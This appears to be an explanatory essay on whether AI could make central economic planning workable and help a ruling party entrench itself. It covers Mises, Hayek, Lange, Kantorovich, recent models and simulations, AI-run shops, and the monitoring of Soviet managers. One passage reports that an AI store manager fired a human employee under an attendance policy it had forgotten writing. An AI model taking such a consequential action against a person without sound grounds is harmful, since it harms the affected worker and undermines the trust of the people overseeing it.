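# AI, state control of the economy and the power of a ruling party

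## Who decides what an economy produces

A government that directs an economy has always depended on many managers and officials, who know things the government does not and can refuse, cheat or bargain. Artificial intelligence (AI) might eventually do enough of their work to end that dependence. It remains unclear whether AI could do this, what would happen to political power if it did, and how a governing elite (the small group that controls the ruling party and the state's main decisions) could use automated allocation to stay in office.

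Economists use "allocation" to mean deciding who gets what, such as which factory receives steel, which district receives electricity, or which applicant gets a loan or a job. An allocation rule is the procedure, human or automated, for making that decision. Queues, auctions and a minister's list of recipients are all allocation rules.

In a market economy with private owners, no single person or body decides what the whole country produces. Firms buy what they expect to use at a profit, prices rise when buyers want more than sellers offer, and owners who misjudge lose money. The government taxes and regulates, but most firms decide what to produce without its orders.

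In a command economy, the state owns most firms and directs production and supply by order. The Soviet Union from the 1930s to the late 1980s is the most complete example. According to the encyclopedia entry *Command Economy*, the defining institution of such an economy is the physical rationing of producers' goods. A factory gets its steel because the plan assigns steel to it, and without that allotment, the factory's money is of little use. Even the Soviet authorities left some things to markets of a kind. Households chose among the goods in the shops, mostly at prices the state had set, and peasants sold food they had grown privately.

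A third arrangement is a market economy under strong party control, of which China is the largest current example. Firms, many of them private, trade at prices that mostly follow supply and demand, but the party appoints the heads of the big state firms and banks, and officials control permits, land and much of the credit. A party that governs this way doesn't need to plan the output of each good, as long as it controls a few allocation rules that no large firm can avoid.

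A good test of power in an economy is what people can do after being refused. Under private ownership, someone turned away by one bank or supplier can usually try another. A Soviet factory typically had to rely on one assigned supplier. In a party-controlled market, a businesswoman can buy steel from anyone, but if she is refused a licence, she may have nowhere else to apply.

### A command economy on paper

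On paper, Soviet orders passed down a hierarchy and reports passed back up. The Politburo, the inner committee of the Communist Party, was at the top and had about ten members in Stalin's day. Party leaders presented the targets for the next five years at each party congress. The five-year plan then became law, though the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes it as more a series of guidelines than a set of direct orders. The Council of Ministers, which ranked below the party leadership, turned party policy into legislation and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bureaucracy, Economic*, could reverse the decisions of any ministry.

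Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, was created in February 1921 to turn the leadership's general directives into working plans. As the encyclopedia entry *Gosplan* explains, it planned for the ministries and not for individual enterprises, apart from some large ones. Each industrial ministry ran a branch such as coal. The ministry divided the branch's target among its enterprises and added up their reports for the planners above, a role that P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* describes as linking centre and periphery. Each enterprise had a legal duty to fulfil its plan.

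The planners' main tool was the material balance, an account of the supply and planned uses of a good. For steel, a planner listed next year's output, imports and stocks on one side and all the uses that ministries had requested on the other. If the requests exceeded the supply, the planner could cut some of them or order more steel. But making more steel took more coal, which upset the coal balance, and mining more coal took more pit props and railway wagons, so each correction required others. Balancing the plan ensured only that supplies covered the planned uses, and a different plan might have produced more of everything from the same materials.

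Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had less power than the chart suggests. It had influence, but Stalin held the power to decide. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research in the Soviet archives that opened after 1991, reports that Gosplan's most comprehensive balances in the early 1930s covered just thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery.

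### The socialist calculation debate

Economists were arguing about whether such a system could work before Gosplan existed. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) argued that if the community owned all the means of production, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. A planner would then have no common unit in which to compare costs.

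Mises used the example of a new railway line, which would make some goods cheaper to carry but would use up labour, iron, coal and machines to build. In a market economy, someone can express both the benefits and the costs in money and compare them. A socialist government could still decide whether to build the line, but it would be relying on what Mises called "vague estimates". Mises conceded that consumer goods would still have exchange values, since people would swap their rations, such as cigars for cigarettes. He also conceded that an economy in which nothing ever changed could, in principle, keep repeating a pattern it had inherited from the market.

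The best-known socialist reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange in 1936. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that a system of simultaneous equations could express the conditions of equilibrium in a socialist economy, and solving it would give the prices that Mises thought impossible. Critics such as Lionel Robbins answered that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations. Lange proposed that a planning board find the prices by trial and error instead. The board would start from any set of prices, raise the price of a good when demand exceeded supply, lower it when supply exceeded demand, and repeat until the two matched.

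Some thirty years later, Lange thought the whole procedure had become old-fashioned. He would now answer his critics, "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. But he admitted that he had only assumed the trial-and-error process would converge, and he accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the facts needed to allocate resources well are scattered among many people, and that no single planner can gather them. He made this objection, known as the knowledge problem, the centre of the debate. Much of the knowledge that matters in business concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption, or a half-empty ship about to sail. The people on the spot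 know these things, but statistics leave them out because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place and quality. A faster computer does not meet Hayek's objection, because the planner would still lack the numbers to put into the equations.

In Hayek's account, prices let people respond to a shortage without knowing what caused it or where it began. If a source of tin fails somewhere in the world, the users of tin see a higher price and use less, their suppliers look for substitutes, and the substitutes become more expensive in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust without anyone ordering them to. Hayek held that everyone plans, and that the dispute was over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately.

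Lange had a good answer to the claim that the calculations for central planning were too hard, and sixty years of progress in computing have strengthened it. He had much less to offer on how planners would get the data. Economists who model AI and centralisation disagree about whether AI can now gather or infer that data.

### Objectives, constraints and shadow prices

Meanwhile, Soviet mathematicians had described exactly what a solved allocation problem looks like. The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), that optimising models appeared there in the late 1930s. His 1939 booklet is the origin of linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of activities when inputs and outputs rise in fixed proportion. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the prize, notes in his own lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*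 (1975), that the work did not become known in the West until the late 1950s or early 1960s. By then George Dantzig and others had rediscovered the method while working on scheduling problems for the United States Air Force.

A program of this kind needs an objective function, which is the quantity to make as large as possible. It needs constraints, the limits that no plan may break. And it needs data on how much of each input every activity uses up. A small invented case shows how these fit together. A factory has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 megawatt-hours of electricity. A tractor takes 2 tonnes and 1 megawatt-hour, a pump takes 1 tonne and 2 megawatt-hours, and the planners score a tractor at 4 points and a pump at 5. With T tractors and P pumps, the problem is:

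- maximise 4T + 5P
- subject to 2T + P ≤ 100 (steel)
- and T + 2P ≤ 80 (electricity), with neither T nor P below zero.

The best plan is 40 tractors and 20 pumps, which uses all the steel and electricity and scores 260. If fractions of a machine are allowed, one more megawatt-hour of electricity would raise the best score to 262, while one more tonne of steel instead would raise it to 261. A shadow price is how much the objective would improve if one more unit of a resource were available, or if a constraint were loosened by one unit. Here the shadow price of electricity is 2 and that of steel is 1.

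Steel and electricity now have values in a common unit, although nobody in this factory has traded anything. That partly answers Mises, provided the data are right. The values also help people who cannot see the whole plan. For example, an engineer might propose a machine that would score 6 points and use 3 tonnes of steel and 2 megawatt-hours of electricity. Those inputs are worth 7 points at the shadow prices, so the engineer can drop the idea without solving the whole problem again.

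Koopmans's general conditions for the best plan are that every activity in use breaks even at the shadow prices, no available activity would make a profit, and any resource left over has a price of zero. These are also the conditions of an ideal competitive market, and Koopmans observes that perfect competition and perfect planning are both efficient in theory, "although neither occurs in reality". McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, restates the result for an economy in which no human works or manages. He defines the objective by what consumers choose to buy, but a government could define it differently.

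The factory example shows how much that choice matters. If the leadership decides that it wants tractors and raises their score from 4 to 12, the best plan becomes 50 tractors and no pumps. Thirty megawatt-hours of electricity go unused, so the shadow price of electricity falls to zero, while that of steel rises to 6, even though the stocks and the technology have not changed. A shadow price measures scarcity relative to a goal, so whoever sets the goal has a large influence on the prices.

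Kantorovich was optimistic about planning with these methods but acknowledged obstacles. Data often contained considerable errors, or did not exist because nobody had needed them before. Consumers' wants were harder to model than factory output, which made it difficult to choose the right objective. Success also depended on something no algorithm supplied, which was giving people a personal interest in reporting correctly and carrying out the decisions.

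### Efficiency, concentration and entrenchment

The factory example took the planners' scores as given, as the calculation debate mostly did. Mises called the structure of the planning body a matter of "subsidiary importance". Gregory and Harrison point out that the main participants assumed a technocratic board that wanted to maximise welfare and dealt directly with enterprises, which left only calculation and incentives to argue about. The regime they found in the archives was "indifferent to calculation" and preoccupied with punishing and deterring its enemies, and its planners maximised something other than welfare. This criticism of the calculation papers seems right, but it would be unfair to Hayek's work as a whole. His *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) is about the politics of planning, and Gregory and Harrison credit him with seeing that such a system tends towards a sole dictator.

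If planners may want something other than the general good, asking whether AI planning would "work" involves three separate questions. The first is efficiency, or whether it would get more of what people want out of the same resources. The second is concentration, or whether fewer people would end up deciding what everyone else receives. The third is entrenchment, or whether those in power would become more likely to stay there whatever the population wants.

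In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, the economist Daron Acemoglu separated the efficiency of central planning from the concentration of power, which writers often treat as one question. He doubted that an AI could match everything markets do with information, but even if it could, he would still worry about the central authority that held the information. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine did not result from a failure to compute the right allocation. Better planning tools might have helped Stalin extract more.

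A recent simulation shows how easily a comparison of planning and markets can leave out the question of power. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports that a computer planner beat two simulated markets in all fifteen of the main test economies. The paper also lists the ways in which the design favoured the planner. In a representative economy, about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm on the market side, and the code fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about efficiency and no evidence about how a planner with that much control would treat people, since the model ruled out abuse.

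Control of an economy can be concentrated in the state without entrenching the ruling party. Economists have applied the term "command economy" to the United States from 1942 to 1946, when officials in Washington decided who got steel and rubber. Elections continued, and in November 1946 the president's party lost both houses of Congress. But the controls were temporary, and according to *Command Economy*, a command system needs at least an authoritarian state to keep it from turning into something else. The American case therefore shows only that this kind of control can exist without entrenchment for a few years.

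A ruling party can entrench itself without running the economy efficiently. A state bank that keeps lending to failing firms wastes capital, but the loans may help keep the party in office if it needs the support of those firms' owners and workers.

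## Whether AI can supply the knowledge that central planners lacked

AI might give central planners the data that Hayek said they would lack, because software can now process records, images and speech, and infer from them some of what people know. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) works out how control of production would change if local knowledge could be sent to the centre, and concludes that AI makes centralised control more efficient than it used to be. The argument works best for firms, and applying it to a state takes several further steps.

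### Headquarters and local managers

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its two cafés. Whoever owns a café decides how to use it and can withhold it in a dispute. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare central ownership, where headquarters owns both cafés, with local ownership, where each manager owns one.

The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The cafés then earn money, and the parties bargain over how to split it. People put in only as much effort as they expect their share to repay.

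Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the money by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the parties could join. They assume that the two managers cannot team up without headquarters. A manager's reward for a little extra effort then has three parts: 1/3 of what the effort adds when all three parties work together, 1/6 of what it adds when the manager works only with headquarters, and 1/2 of what it adds when the manager works alone. The last part is zero unless the manager owns the café and so could keep it open if talks with the chain broke down.

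Two numbers then decide which arrangement is better. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters, and lies between 0 and 1. Let v be the value of a little extra effort when one manager and headquarters work with one café. The part of the reward that comes from all three working together is the same in both cases, so it drops out, and what remains is:

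- under central ownership, λv/6
- under local ownership, v/6 + αv/2.

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so if this condition holds, everyone puts in more effort under central ownership. The extra effort raises the total, because people who receive only part of what their effort adds would otherwise do too little. If managers could get a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), central ownership is certain to produce the larger total when joint direction makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

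Brynjolfsson and Hitzig bring in Hayek by adding a second asset for each café, the manager's local knowledge, and supposing that the café is useless without it. If the knowledge cannot be transferred, a headquarters that owns both cafés and falls out with one manager is left with a café it cannot run. Owning that café then adds nothing to what headquarters can do with the other manager. The multiplier λ disappears from the comparison, and central ownership only takes away the managers' fallback, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

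### How AI changes the result

Hayek's conclusion now depends on whether the knowledge can be transferred. Much of what a manager knows is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot easily write down or pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns a growing share of it into data or model weights that anyone can copy. Software digitises old records, extracts skills from traces of expert work such as transcripts and driving data, and finds patterns, for instance in fraud, that no person could have listed. Some of Hayek's own examples now look easy to capture, since sensors and booking systems can record an idle machine or a half-empty ship without a report from anyone on the spot.

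Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own the café and the knowledge together, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar cafés and suppose that headquarters can process only K of them, so that the other cafés get no coordination gain. A manager's reward now gives a weight w = (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) to effort made with headquarters while some other managers stay out, and still gives 1/2 to effort made alone. Adding up all the managers' rewards, and again leaving out the part that is the same in both cases, gives:

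- under central ownership, K × w × λv
- under local ownership, N × (wv + αv/2).

Central ownership therefore yields more in total if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can process only 10 of them, a level few businesses could reach. The threshold falls to 2.4 if headquarters can process 50, and to 1.2 if it can process all 100. Gosplan's balances in the early 1930s covered a few dozen goods in an economy with many thousands, so K was tiny compared with N. Larger AI models that take in thousands of pages at once, and search tools that find the relevant facts in a large database, raise K without changing how much local managers know.

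The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since central ownership can still be better when λ is below the threshold, for example if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'. So the fall from 12.0 to 1.2 shows that centralising becomes easier to justify, but not how many real organisations should do it. Nobody has measured λ or α for a national economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give every combination of cafés the same λ, a simplification they call "quite strong". In a real economy, a power station and a steelworks gain far more from joint planning than two hairdressers do.

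A more serious limit for politics is that the people in the model choose ownership together to maximise total output. Dictatorships don't do this. The Soviet state, for example, forced peasants into collective farms. A ruler may take control of an industry even if it then produces less, as long as the ruler gets a larger share or feels safer. The model therefore cannot predict what a ruling party would do. But it does suggest that AI could reduce the output lost through centralisation, so a party that wants control for its own reasons would give up less to get it.

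### From retail chains to whole economies

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from American shops. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to set when each store mixed dough, when it baked, whether it called in extra staff and when it handed out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". In 1987, Walmart began linking its stores to its headquarters by satellite. By 1991 it had a system that generated restocking orders for each store automatically, and central managers, not store managers, decided what each shop would stock.

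Retailing as a whole has also become more concentrated. The four largest firms' share rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that spend heavily on information technology grow larger.

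The two company histories are good evidence that information technology can move decisions from shops to headquarters. The concentration figures are weaker evidence, because a firm can sell more and still leave decisions to its local managers, and chains can spread for reasons that have little to do with knowledge, such as buying in bulk. Most of the change also came before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful systems will do.

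They also list reasons why some decisions would stay local. Data is scarce for rare situations, and unusual tastes are hard to predict. A distant controller may react too slowly, which is why a rover on Mars has to steer itself. Laws may require a human decision, and local judgment may be worth more in turbulent times. They expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but this is a forecast about AI that the model does not establish.

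A retail chain is also very different from a country. Walmart's planners buy from suppliers at market prices, can compare their costs with those of rivals, and lose money if they plan badly. Followers of Mises think this difference settles the matter. The Property and Freedom Society's talk *ammous debunking the ai can solve the socialist calculation problem nonsense* (2026) contrasts Amazon, which plans for hundreds of millions of people, with Soviet Estonia, which was tiny and still failed. The speaker argues that Amazon can calculate because it and everyone it deals with own property, whereas an Estonian minister could not calculate, however much he knew. This is a strong objection to using Amazon or Walmart as proof that a state could plan everything. It has much less force against a party that plans a few sectors and leaves most trade alone, because that party can see the prices in the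 rest of the economy.

### Knowledge can also flow outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well decentralise. He points out that in a restaurant franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes tacit knowledge easy to copy, the restaurant owner could get the chain's skills in forecasting demand and managing stock, and might no longer need the chain.

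Goldfarb adds that more powerful AI could let one person do work that used to take a department. He argues that this is already happening to some extent, citing an experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. Platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools for payments and logistics while leaving the business decisions to them. Generative AI has also spread faster than personal computers or the internet did, with 40 per cent of American adults under 65 using it by late 2024. Goldfarb sees no reason why more powerful systems would spread less widely, though he says this depends on regulation and on competition between AI developers.

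Brynjolfsson and Hitzig already accept that knowledge could move from headquarters to the branches, but think that the centre would still have the advantage where the gains from coordination are large. In their formula, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α, because AI lets her do more alone. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8 for the 100 cafés, the threshold for λ rises from 1.2 to 1.8 even when headquarters can process all of them. AI raises K, which favours the centre, but may also raise α, which favours the branches. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between industries.

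Goldfarb's argument seems right about firms in a competitive market, where the owner can leave the chain. It applies less where one authority controls something everyone needs, such as permits, because good forecasting software cannot replace a permit. Goldfarb himself doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies, and leaves that question for others to judge.

### Plans that computers have already solved

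Computing a plan is now fairly easy if planners have the data. Soviet planners corrected their balances one at a time, but input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, solves them all together. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, and households want 95 tonnes of coal. The mines must then dig 100 tonnes of coal, 95 for households and 5 for the steelworks, and the steelworks must make 10 tonnes of steel, all for the mines. For any number of goods, the equation is x = Ax + d, where x is the list of total outputs, A is the table of inputs needed per unit of output, and d is the list of what final users want.

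Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, proposed doing this every night for a whole country, in physical quantities and without prices. The computer would draw up a year's schedule of daily output without allowing for how events might turn out ("open loop"). The next night it would use the day's results to draw up a new schedule, so mistakes could be corrected before the next annual plan. Factories would report how their needs change with output, such as how much milk they need to make one pound of cheese and how much to make two, and citizens would report what they wanted. In Samothrakis's tests, planning for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods was trivial on ordinary hardware.

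Samothrakis assumed that everyone in the plan would want to cooperate, which Soviet officials often did not. He also accepted that Hayek's objection would have force if tastes differed widely and changed constantly. But he thought that most people want much the same basics, such as food, shelter and electricity, and he proposed planning those and leaving the rest to the market. That division is sensible, because past demand predicts next week's electricity use much better than it predicts next year's fashions. But because he proposed planning only the basics, his results offer little support for planning a whole economy.

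In a more ambitious simulation from June 2026, Fernández Salguero compared a computer planner with two markets in simulated economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, solved the input-output equations and prioritised essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted output as prices changed over ten rounds. The second market added more hedging and smoother prices. A separate program scored each result on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet need, inequality, pollution and administrative cost. Lower scores were better.

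In the ten training economies, the planner's average score was 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the improved one. In five further economies, the planner scored 0.11 and the markets' scores barely changed. Fernández Salguero also searched for combinations of bad data, cyberattacks, corruption and other shocks that would make the planner lose, and found none. The planner came closest to losing when factories were short of capacity, with 0.24 against 0.32. But each search had only eighteen steps to explore ten kinds of shock, so it could easily have missed a weakness.

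The simulation is a weak test of the knowledge problem because the planner started with the true table of inputs, the capacity of every sector and a measure of hidden local conditions, which is much of the information that Hayek thought nobody could collect. Firms in the simulated markets did not buy inputs from one another, and no new firm could enter a sector that had no producer. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet and the ordinary market left 78 per cent, but only the planner had a rule for putting essential goods first. Elected governments have rationed fuel too, so the gap is better evidence about rationing than about planning.

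According to both projects, the arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. Fernández Salguero's computer solved the production equations for 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second.

### Whether an automated planner would need markets

McAllester argues from Kantorovich's mathematics that even an economy run entirely by machines might be better off leaving decisions to competing agents than making them all in one vast calculation. The best plan meets the same conditions as an ideal competitive market, so separate agents pursuing profit at the plan's shadow prices would have no reason to depart from it.

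The theorem supports free markets less than it seems to, because it doesn't specify who sets the prices or who owns the agents. A government could compute the shadow prices, send them to thousands of software agents and let each one decide locally, but choose the objective itself and keep the ability to shut the agents down, so power over the economy would still be concentrated.

McAllester's version depends on only one real market, the market for consumer goods. His objective values these goods at the prices people pay for them, and since those prices change as output changes, the system has to keep measuring them. It can compute prices for engines that are built into cars and never sold in shops, but the prices of the cars have to come from what buyers pay. The model is also static and linear, so it leaves out new products and cannot show how an economy would reach the best plan.

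### Knowledge that exists only once people act

In 2026 the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu brought the argument to a wider public, arguing that AI might lead to the socialist planned economy of twentieth-century dreams instead of a more intense capitalism. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) quotes his central claim that such an economy was "never remotely realistic — until now". Sandbu suggested that AI could predict who wants what, and who can produce it at what cost, better than market prices can summarise that information.

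In *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, the economics blogger Streetwise Professor accepts that AI might predict which car someone would like, but doubts that it could know how much leisure that person would give up to pay for it, a preference that can change from day to day. Knowledge about production is no easier to gather, because machines break and workers learn better ways of using them that they never write down, and even firms struggle to find out what their own employees know.

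The point about leisure is a fair objection to a planner who tries to predict everything. But a planner could instead let people choose their hours and spend their wages as they like, and observe what they do.

A deeper objection is that a planner might destroy its own source of data. Sandbu proposed that AI could learn from the prices in vast numbers of transactions. Streetwise Professor answers that if AI allocates the resources, those transactions will never happen. People who consider buying a factory study it carefully because their money is at risk, and the price they offer reflects what they learn. Without buyers, nobody does that work. This is a strong objection to abolishing all markets but a weak one to a state that keeps most of them and intervenes at a few points.

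Electricity markets show how much can be calculated centrally while people still trade. In parts of the United States, a central operator collects offers from power stations and bids from buyers, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes, and a computer works out which stations should run. Streetwise Professor notes that this closely resembles what Lange and his fellow socialist Abba Lerner proposed. The operator can run the calculation because the stations' owners supply the numbers and have money at stake when they do. A state that owned every station could use the same program, but it would need another way to get honest offers.

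Some of the knowledge a plan would need does not exist yet. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), from the Dutch pension investor APG, uses the example of the iPhone. Consumers were not asking for one in 2006, and Apple learned how much demand there was only by selling it. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives a similar example, the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 even though its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. More survey data would not have helped, since the product itself created part of the demand.

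Novelty is probably the best argument against complete central planning, even though AI systems can also propose products and run trials, as APG concedes. Someone still has to decide which ideas get money and which failures deserve a second chance. In a market, an inventor rejected by one investor can try another, and many of the best ideas probably looked bad to the first people who saw them. To support such ideas, a planner with a single budget would have to fund projects that its own forecasts rated poorly, and a ruling party might have political reasons not to.

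Cosmos Institute also argues against the claim that AI can absorb tacit knowledge. A bank manager who meets a borrower may sense that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time. She could not list the clues, and a dataset of past loans would contain only what somebody chose to record. Cosmos Institute concedes, however, that the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, used driving as an example of a skill that no schooling in theory could replace, and there are now good self-driving cars. So a machine can acquire a skill that nobody has managed to write down. It cannot learn from clues that no one recorded, but in lending that may be a smaller handicap than Cosmos Institute suggests.

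Some AI developers share these doubts. Thinking Machines cited Hayek and described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted on the blog Café Hayek by DBx, 2026). The company argued that anyone trying to gather such knowledge for one central AI would face the same difficulty the planners did.

These critics mostly compare AI planning with a well-working market. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay replied that this standard is too high, because a state could fall far short of perfect planning and still plan perhaps ten times better than it does now. Comparing AI planning with the state's current planning is more useful for a ruling party, which could get more out of the power stations, railways and banks it already controls without being better than Apple at inventing phones.

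### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The theory assumes AI that can do all the thinking humans do. Current systems are improving quickly, but their abilities are uneven. AI agents that write software can now work on their own for hours, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which AI models run a simulated business.

Such agents should suit much of the work in a planning office. Building a model of freight traffic, cleaning a ministry's data and writing the program that solves a production plan are largely coding tasks, and someone can check the results. It is much harder to check whether a five-year plan was good than whether a program runs.

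A planner needs reliability as well as skill, because small error rates compound over a long plan. A system that got each step right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete a fifty-step plan without error only about 36 per cent of the time. Real planners check and correct their work, and an AI planner could do the same. But a single model's errors may not be independent. If one model took over the decisions of a thousand local managers, who make different mistakes, it could repeat the same mistake across all of their areas.

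Running a small business is closer to the job of a café manager in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. They mention an early trial in which an AI model made every key decision for a small shop, failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices. Newer AI models do much better in simulation. Andon Labs has each one run a simulated vending business for a year and ranks them by final bank balance. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200.

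Real shops have been harder for AI to run. In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café, and business was booming two weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Andon Market, the company's San Francisco shop, opened in April 2026 under an AI manager called Luna and has done worse. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). A visitor in September found no customers and a shop losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

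One shop and one café are a very small sample, and neither is a normal business. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise the company behind it. Still, Hayek would have expected the gap between the simulation and the shop, because the simulation's designers decided in advance what could happen, while the San Francisco shop depended on what people in one neighbourhood wanted to buy.

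Luna also had an advantage that a national planner would lack. Its suppliers quoted prices and its customers could shop elsewhere, so the failure showed up in the accounts within months. If the state owned the only shop in town, people would have to buy there anyway, and the accounts might not show the failure.

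## Why rulers depend on managers and officials, and what changes if AI does their work

A planner with perfect data would still need people to carry out the plan, and some of them would rather do something else. Economists call the person who gives an order the principal and the person who must carry it out the agent. Their interests differ, and the agent usually knows more about her own work than the principal. Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, finds this difficulty at every level of the Soviet economy. Officials kept issuing new instructions, which their subordinates rarely followed exactly, and then struggled to find out what had happened.

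### The minister and the factory manager

Harrison describes the problem as a game. A minister, say, orders a factory manager to produce output worth x and advances her a wage, w. In a market she could turn the job down. In a command system, refusing counts as mutiny or desertion, which leaves her three options:

- She can obey. She keeps w, and the minister gains x − w.
- She can shirk. She keeps w and also saves herself effort worth e, while the minister loses w.
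- She can steal. She puts what the minister advanced into a private deal, perhaps with a black-market trader. Her share of the deal is worth q and she has a chance p of actually getting it, so on average she gains p × q. The minister again loses w.

Harrison calls p "honour among thieves". It is low when someone's partners in an illegal deal are likely to cheat her, since she can't take them to court over it.

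If the two deal with each other only once, the manager never obeys, because w + e is more than w however high the wage is. Repeated dealing gives the minister something to threaten. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the manager puts on next year compared with this one. With δ = 0.8, a payment due next year is worth 80 per cent as much to her as the same payment now. A career of obedience is then worth w + δw + δ²w and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − δ). If the minister dismisses her at the first offence and leaves her with nothing, she obeys as long as:

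- w/(1 − δ) ≥ w + e, so that shirking does not pay
- w/(1 − δ) ≥ p × q, so that stealing does not pay.

If the effort is worth 20 to the manager and δ is 0.8, a wage of 5 is enough to stop her shirking. A manager who expects to lose her job anyway, for example in a purge, has less reason to think ahead, so her δ is lower. If it were 0.2, the minister would have to pay her 80.

### What closer monitoring does to managers' pay

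The threat works only if the minister finds out about the offence. Harrison discusses monitoring at length but does not put the chance of detection into the game, so the following extension is made here and is not his. Let m be the chance of catching a shirker in any one year. Shirking saves the manager e now. With probability m, it also costs her all her later wages, which are worth δw/(1 − δ) to her today. She therefore obeys if m × δw/(1 − δ) is at least e, which means that

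w ≥ e(1 − δ)/(δm).

With e = 20 and δ = 0.8, the wage needed is 5/m:

| Chance of catching a shirker each year (m) | Lowest wage that prevents shirking |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 5 |

At m = 0.05, the minister pays 100 for obedience that would cost him 5 if he saw everything. The other 95 is a rent, meaning pay above what the job would otherwise require, and the manager gets it because she is hard to watch. Replacing her would not save the money, since her successor would be just as hard to watch. If m rises to 0.5, her wage falls by nine-tenths, and she has much less to spend on favours and on clients of her own. Most of the saving comes from the first improvements in monitoring. Going from 0.05 to 0.10 saves the minister 50, while going from 0.5 to certainty saves only 5, so even a crude monitoring system could change the relationship a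 good deal.

The figures assume that a dismissed manager has nothing else to live on. A worker with other options might refuse to give up leisure worth 20 for a wage of 10. If the manager could earn u elsewhere, the minister would have to pay her u on top of the amounts in the table. Monitoring therefore gives more power to a state that controls most of the jobs than to one employer among many.

Catching shirkers doesn't prevent theft, so the minister has to deter it separately. Suppose a private deal would bring the manager 200 and has an even chance of succeeding. It is worth 100 to her on average, and she needs a wage of at least 20 to resist it. Once m passes 0.25, her wage depends on the temptation to steal, and the minister gains nothing from watching her work habits more closely. To lower the wage further, he would have to make the deals riskier or less profitable, perhaps by requiring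 electronic payments that leave a record.

Wrongful dismissals also raise the wage needed. If m is 0.5 but the system also dismisses one obedient manager in ten every year, the wage needed rises from 10 to 17.5, because a manager who obeys can still lose her job. If the system dismissed the obedient as often as the idle, no wage would be high enough to make managers obey. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union came close to this in the 1930s and 1940s, when output depended so much on luck that punishment for supposed shirking was nearly random.

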